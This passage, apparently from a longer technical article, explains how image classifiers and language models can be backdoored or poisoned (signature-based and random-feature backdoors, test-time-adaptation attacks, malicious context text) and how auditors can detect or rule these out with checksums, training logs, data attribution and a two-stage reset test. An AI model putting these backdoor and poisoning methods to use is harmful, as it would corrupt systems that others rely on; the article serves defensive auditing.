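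$$\tilde h(m,\sigma)=\begin{cases}-h(m,\sigma) & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m,\\ \;\;\,h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To flip a label, the attacker replaces the input's low-order digits with a valid signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse) exist. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

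An auditor who can only send inputs can't tell whether this backdoor is present. To find an input on which the two classifiers disagree, she would have to forge a signature. This is true even if she has the original classifier and can read the code of both. Searching for triggers therefore fails, as does comparing outputs on clean inputs. The backdoor can also survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent no longer changes it.

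The auditor can, however, see that the code contains a signature check, because this construction makes no attempt to hide it.

#### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction hides the backdoor from someone who can read every weight. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The trainer draws the vectors *g*<sub>*i*</sub> at random and never adjusts them. Training sets only the output weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. A dishonest trainer follows the procedure faithfully on the right data but draws the *g*<sub>*i*</sub> from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret vector κ. For every *i*, the product *g*<sub>*i*</sub>·κ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding κ to an input therefore moves every cosine by about half a turn:

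$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)+\pi\big) = -\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big).$$

All the terms change sign, so the sum does too, and the label flips. The same small κ works for any input.

Telling these vectors from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use these problems to build schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. A version with ReLU units relies on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a planted clique, a fully connected group of points hidden in a random network. If the assumption holds, an auditor with the weights, the training data and the training code cannot efficiently determine whether the classifier has a backdoor.

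Suppose a training method is guaranteed to produce a classifier with no adversarial examples. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method's output, she can produce a second classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test will tell the two apart. No efficient test could then certify that a classifier from an untrusted source is robust.

Unlike the first backdoor, the second stays hidden only until someone obtains an altered input together with its original. That person can subtract them to get κ, then compute *g*<sub>*i*</sub>·κ for every hidden unit. The fractional parts of these products would all lie near one half, whereas without the backdoor they would be scattered between 0 and 1.

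#### Extensions and a counterargument

The second construction covers networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training, whereas ordinary training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. According to Khilar's survey of later work, Choudhary and colleagues extended the result to pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers, where the backdoor also can't be detected from the parameters. In 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa obtained a stronger result for a class of deep networks, in which even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't find the backdoor in the weights.

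As Khilar points out, all of these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights herself, as a firm that a bank hires to train a model could. They don't cover someone who can only slip poisoned images into a public data set and wait for others to train on them. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this second attacker can't install a signature check. Poisoning works only if ordinary training learns to recognise the trigger from examples, and a signature check is designed to be impossible to learn that way. An auditor who has the weights can in principle reconstruct any trigger that training can learn.

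If Kaneko is right, the cryptographic results matter most when the model's supplier is under suspicion. They don't show that undetectable backdoors are common, and judging by the descriptions, none of the backdoors planted in TrojAI was of this type.

### What outside records can settle

When an auditor can't determine a model's history from the model alone, they need outside evidence. The best kind is a reference copy from before the suspected tampering. Comparing the checksums of the two would expose even a cryptographic backdoor added later, without anyone having to find the trigger first.

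Fine-tuning legitimately changes a large share of the weights, so a mismatch between a fine-tuned model and its base model doesn't prove tampering. The auditor has to interpret the differences, as Khilar does.

An auditor can use training logs to examine the period before any copy of the classifier existed. If the trainer recorded the data, the code and the random numbers, the auditor can repeat the training and check that she gets the same weights. This takes some care on graphics processors, because rounding can differ between runs. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation could in principle replace the repetition, but producing them takes the trainer considerably more work than the training itself.

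A match shows only that the weights came from the recorded inputs. In the random-features construction, the logs would match because the trainer did use the recorded random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore want the random numbers certified too. The client could supply them, the trainer could prove they were drawn properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, in which case only one server needs to be honest. These checks help when the client knows exactly which procedure she wants and is only buying computing time. If she is paying for the trainer's expertise, there is no agreed procedure to check against.

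Logs also can't show that the data was clean. For that, the auditor has to trace the error to particular training examples, and Khaddaj and colleagues offer a way to do it. Let φ be a feature, such as "contains a hat", and let *g*<sub>φ</sub>(*k*) be a model's average output on images with that feature when exactly *k* of its training images had it. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such image:

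$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k) .$$

To measure this, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed those images' labels to one class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Because the halves contained different numbers of red squares, they could compare models trained on more of them with models trained on fewer. Their detector uses an approximation that takes less computation. It flags the images that contain the strongest feature in the data, which they assume is the trigger. If a natural feature is stronger, the detector will flag the images that contain that feature instead. They accept this because, they argue, the natural feature would then make the better trigger.

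Once the auditor has a list of suspect images, she can retrain the model without them and test the patch again. If the error disappears across several training runs, those images caused it. This is stronger evidence than any scan of the finished model, but it requires the original training set, which publishers often don't release. Retraining also doesn't identify who was responsible. With the cats in hats, it would show that the hats caused the error, but the auditor would still have to find out where the photographs came from.

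## Classifiers that update while in use

A reference copy shows a classifier as it was when someone saved it. Some classifiers keep changing because their software updates stored values as inputs arrive. An attacker who can only send inputs to such a classifier may be able to change how it labels other people's inputs, which an ordinary adversarial example can't do.

Whether such a system has changed depends on which values we mean. Weights persist from one input to the next, as do some other values, such as running averages or a file of saved instructions. Activations are temporary, though a language model keeps them while the text that produced them remains in its context (the text it can currently read).

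### Batch normalisation left in training mode

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations to keep them in a convenient range. Such a layer turns an activation *a* into

$$\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta .$$

Training learns γ and β in the same way as other weights. The values μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over a set of images, and a software setting determines which set. In training mode, as *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) explains, the layer uses the images in the current batch. In evaluation mode, it uses running averages stored during training. Training mode also moves the stored values towards those of each new batch:

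$$\mu_{\text{stored}} \leftarrow (1-m)\,\mu_{\text{stored}} + m\,\mu_{\text{batch}} .$$

The momentum *m* is a constant that training doesn't adjust, and evaluation mode switches the update off, as *DisCoPatch* (2025) notes. The update needs no labels, loss or gradient, so an experimenter who forgets to switch to evaluation mode changes the classifier just by running images through it. *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (2022) describes deliberately passing adversarial examples through a trained network to update its averages, but the new averages did not give the network any meaningful robustness.

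Suppose the four-input classifier's score passes through a batch normalisation layer with γ = 1, β = 0 and a stored mean of zero. The label is "positive" if the result is above zero, so σ can be ignored because dividing by it never changes the sign. In evaluation mode, the layer only rescales the two clean inputs' scores of 0.15 and 0.10, so both are "positive".

Now the experimenter leaves the layer in training mode, and the clean inputs arrive in a batch with two of the attacker's inputs, (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.4), which score 0.45 and 0.50. The batch mean is 0.30. Both clean inputs score below it and are classified as "negative", although nobody altered them. If *m* is 0.1 and the same batch keeps arriving, the stored mean also drifts. The last two columns show what the clean inputs would score, before division by σ, if the experimenter then switched to evaluation mode.

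| Batches so far | Stored mean | First clean input | Second clean input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.120 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 0.103 | 0.047 | −0.003 |
| 7 | 0.157 | −0.007 | −0.057 |

After seven batches, the classifier mislabels both clean inputs even when each arrives alone. The weights *w*, γ and β have not changed, so a checksum of the weights alone would still match.

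With ordinary data, it often makes little difference whether the network normalizes with batch statistics or stored ones, because the two usually agree by the end of training. They agree less well in adversarial training. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* reports that in a ResNet-152 the batch means matched the stored ones, but the variances still differed in some channels.

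The choice between stored averages and averages from the batch can greatly affect a classifier's accuracy under attack. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) reports that an MNIST classifier attacked with an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method was 7% accurate with stored averages and 69% accurate with batch averages. Readers can't tell which classifier an experiment measured unless they know which averages it used.

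### Models that adapt on purpose

Test-time adaptation makes deliberate use of such updates. A classifier trained on clear photographs may do badly on foggy ones, and its owner may have no labelled foggy photographs to retrain it on. The system therefore adjusts itself to each batch of unlabelled inputs and then labels that batch:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\mathcal{A}(\theta_t, X_t), \qquad \text{labels}=f_{\theta_{t+1}}(X_t).$$

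Here *X*<sub>*t*</sub> is the batch that arrives at step *t*, and 𝒜 is the adaptation method. The simplest method, TeBN, only recomputes the batch normalisation averages from the current batch, and it carries nothing forward to the next. TENT recomputes them too, but it also takes a gradient step on some of the weights, usually γ and β, and keeps the new weights for the next batch. The step is meant to make the predictions more confident by reducing their entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many labels.

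In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed that a few malicious images in a batch can change the labels a model gives to clean images in the same batch. Their attack picks a clean target image and a wrong label. Without altering the target, it adjusts the pixels of the malicious images by gradient descent until the adapted model gives the target that label.

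The tests used batches of 200 images from CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which are versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with added noise, snow and similar corruptions. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the classifier assigned the attacker's label to the target.

| Images | Malicious images out of 200 | TeBN | TENT and four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2%–25.3% |
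| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8% | 82.9%–86.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 57.9%–75.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5% | 92.8%–98.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100% | 100% |

In most of these experiments, the malicious images could be any valid images. When each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, the attack on ImageNet-C needed 32 malicious images to get close to 100% success. A variant that targeted every clean image used 20 malicious images and raised TENT's error on ImageNet-C from 45.5% to 75.0%.

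TeBN was the easiest method to attack, although it doesn't change any weights. Wu and colleagues mostly computed their attacks through the batch averages and ignored the weight update. They found that this worked about as well and didn't require knowing which method the victim used. Their success rates are therefore mainly evidence about how inputs in the same batch affect each other, and weaker evidence about lasting damage to the model.

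TeBN is still a fixed function if its input is taken to be the whole batch of 200 images rather than a single image. The attacker alters some images in the batch and causes an error on another, much as in an ordinary adversarial example. TENT, by contrast, changes its stored weights when it processes a batch, and the next user gets the new weights.

Wu and colleagues' best defences limited how far a batch could move the averages. When they started from an adversarially trained model and gave the training averages 60% of the weight, the success rate of attacks using 20 malicious ImageNet-C images fell to about 20%.

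#### How realistic the attacks are

Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker, such as a malicious insider, who knows the model's current weights and can read other users' images. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) objected that this exaggerates the danger, because an adapting model's weights change constantly on a server the attacker doesn't control, and a cloud service doesn't normally show one customer another's queries. They also criticised another early attack, TePA, for injecting all its poison before adaptation begins.

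In Su and colleagues' tests, the attacker knows only the original model, which might be a public download, and sees only her own images and the adapting model's outputs for them. She uses those outputs to keep a local imitation of the adapting model up to date. The table shows error rates on other users' images from CIFAR-10-C. The third column is for Wu and colleagues' attack, modified to fit these limits, and the last is for the stronger of Su and colleagues' two attacks on each method.

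| Adaptation method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack, modified | Su and colleagues' stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |

Without adaptation, the same network misclassified 43.8% of these images. Under attack, TENT therefore did much worse than no adaptation, while CoTTA and ROID kept nearly all their benefit. The attack that most damaged TENT submits images for which the model gives the correct label very low probability and spreads the rest across the other labels. Because TENT updates the weights to reduce uncertainty, these uncertain images produce large updates.

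CoTTA and ROID average their weights over time, so one bad batch has less influence. Su and colleagues list weight averaging among promising defences, along with ignoring uncertain inputs and randomly restoring some weights to their original values. The criticism of the early threat models seems right for methods like these, but it doesn't show that TENT is secure. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) summarises the earlier studies as showing that a few poisoned inputs can substantially degrade adaptation, though judging by these figures, the damage depends heavily on the method.

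#### A backdoor that comes from the batch

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, produced something like a backdoor in a clean pretrained model while it was in use. The model gives inputs with the attacker's trigger her chosen label about 90% of the time, and its predictions on other inputs stay close to normal. The attacker knows the original model but not the adaptation method, and she can't see anyone else's inputs. The trigger could be a sticker on an object that a victim later photographs.

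To prepare the attack, the attacker repeatedly splits her own images into three groups, which stand in for images with the trigger, malicious images and ordinary users' images. She adjusts the malicious images so that the triggered ones get the target label and predictions on the ordinary ones hardly change. These two aims conflicted in 99.9% of the optimisation steps, so Nguyen and Nguyen give priority to the first. They argue that earlier targeted attacks are easy to notice because they push many similar images to the same label, and an operator can see that one label is becoming suspiciously common without knowing the correct labels.

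As with the planted backdoors described earlier, the error needs both a trigger and a changed classifier. But this attack works when the helpers are in the same batch as the victim, and Nguyen and Nguyen compute it from how images in a batch affect one another in the original model. The attacker may also have to keep sending images, whereas a planted backdoor can remain in the weights for years.

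### Text in the context of a language model

Language models can learn a new task from examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe the prompt as implicitly modifying some of the model's weights. If this were literally true, any text an attacker gets into the context would change the network.

Their result concerns a transformer block, the unit from which most language models are built up. An attention layer combines the current token *x* with information from the context *C*, and a small feedforward network processes the result. Let *A*(*C*, *x*) be the attention layer's output with the context, *A*(*x*) its output without it, and *W* the feedforward network's first weight matrix. The context changes the vector that *W* multiplies, so the rank-one formula for imitating a perturbation applies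 directly:

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\|A(x)\|^2} .$$

A block with weights *W* + Δ*W* and no context gives exactly the same output for *x* as the original block with the context. The proof requires only that *A*(*x*) isn't zero. The version that Liew and colleagues use for a model's final block is an approximation. Blocks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also need a change to a bias.

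The proof does not depend on how attention works. It covers any layer that can optionally take a context, even in an untrained network with random weights. This generality limits what the theorem can explain, since a random network doesn't learn tasks from its prompt. Dherin and colleagues confirmed the equality on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the two computations agreed to about 10<sup>−6</sup>.

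Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, pointed out that the earlier result covered only the last token and the first block, and that its skip connections did not quite match those of real transformers. They extended the proof to every token and block, with standard skip connections and layer normalisation. Their tests also used small transformers and linear regression.

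Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the original proof to designs such as Gemma and Llama, which lack the bias it relied on. Three of the four authors also worked on the original paper. The researchers removed the prompt from a Gemma 3 model, changed the weights according to their formulas, and compared its output with that of the normal model. With 32-bit numbers, the two models chose the same token at every step. With a common 16-bit format, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens. Changing the formulas to reduce rounding errors raised this to 100%. The method also worked on Falcon, and on Gemma with an image in the prompt.

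#### Why the stored weights stay the same

In these experiments, the researchers changed the weights to show that the output would be the same. A model in normal use never changes its weights. Dherin and colleagues call the weight change "implicit" to mean that it belongs to a different computation, which would give the same output but which the hardware doesn't perform.

Each token needs its own Δ*W*, just as attacks on different images need different weight changes. The four-input classifier's weights must change by about (−0.129, −0.086, −0.108, −0.086) to imitate the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) on the first clean input, and by about (−0.098, −0.078, −0.118, −0.098) to imitate it on the second. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute the weights for every token they generated. They also caution that expressing a context as a weight change doesn't show that the model runs a learning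 algorithm of that kind.

When the user clears the context, *A*(*C*, *x*) becomes *A*(*x*) and Δ*W* becomes zero, so the next conversation starts from the same *W* as the last one. Malicious text can distort every answer in a long conversation without changing *W*, because the model processes that text again (or uses saved activations from it) each time it produces a token.

A system can be built to make the effect of a context permanent. Dherin and colleagues combine the changes for many tokens into a "thought patch", a single weight change that approximates the context's effect for any query. They tested it on a one-layer transformer. Saving such a patch into a model would actually change its weights. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) compares ordinary transformers with "plastic" ones that make explicit, persistent weight changes as they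 process input.

*Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (2025) describes a method that edits instructions stored outside the network, without changing the network itself. Those instructions persist, so starting a new conversation would not remove a malicious one.

### The reset test

The same test works for all of these systems. The tester resets the system, presents a clean input that the system labelled correctly before the suspected attack, and checks whether the error persists. Resetting in two stages helps, because the stage at which the error disappears shows what was causing it.

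In the first stage, the investigator removes only what is temporary and leaves the stored values as they are. Before starting, she should save a copy of those values and switch off further updates, since otherwise the test itself changes the system. She then starts a new conversation, or puts the clean input in a batch with other clean inputs. In the second stage, she restores every stored value from a trusted copy, including running averages, adapted weights and saved instructions.

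| Cause of the original error | Clean input after the first stage | Clean input after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial example | Correct | Correct |
| Malicious images in a TeBN batch | Correct | Correct |
| Malicious text in the context | Correct | Correct |
| Running averages that drifted in training mode | May be wrong | Correct |
| Weights adapted to malicious inputs, as in TENT | May be wrong | Correct |
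| Malicious instructions saved outside the network | May be wrong | Correct |
| Targeted poisoning before deployment | May be wrong | May be wrong |

In the batch normalisation example, the first clean input still scores −0.007 after the attacker's images are gone, so the error persists after the first stage. Restoring the stored mean to zero brings the score back to 0.15. If an error persists after both stages, its cause is in the trusted copy itself or in something the investigator forgot to restore.

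A clean input won't reveal a backdoor, so the investigator should repeat both stages with the suspected trigger in place. For an attack like Nguyen and Nguyen's, the investigator should put the triggered input in a batch without the attacker's images. If the trigger no longer works, the effect came from the attacker's batch.

An error that disappears only in the second stage shows that stored values had changed, but not that an attacker changed them. Adaptation can cause errors without an attacker. On CIFAR-100-C, Su and colleagues found that TENT mislabelled 60.3% of images, compared with 46.2% for the same network without adaptation. If the operator saved the inputs in their original order, she can replay them on the trusted copy with and without the suspect's inputs and see which run reproduces the error.
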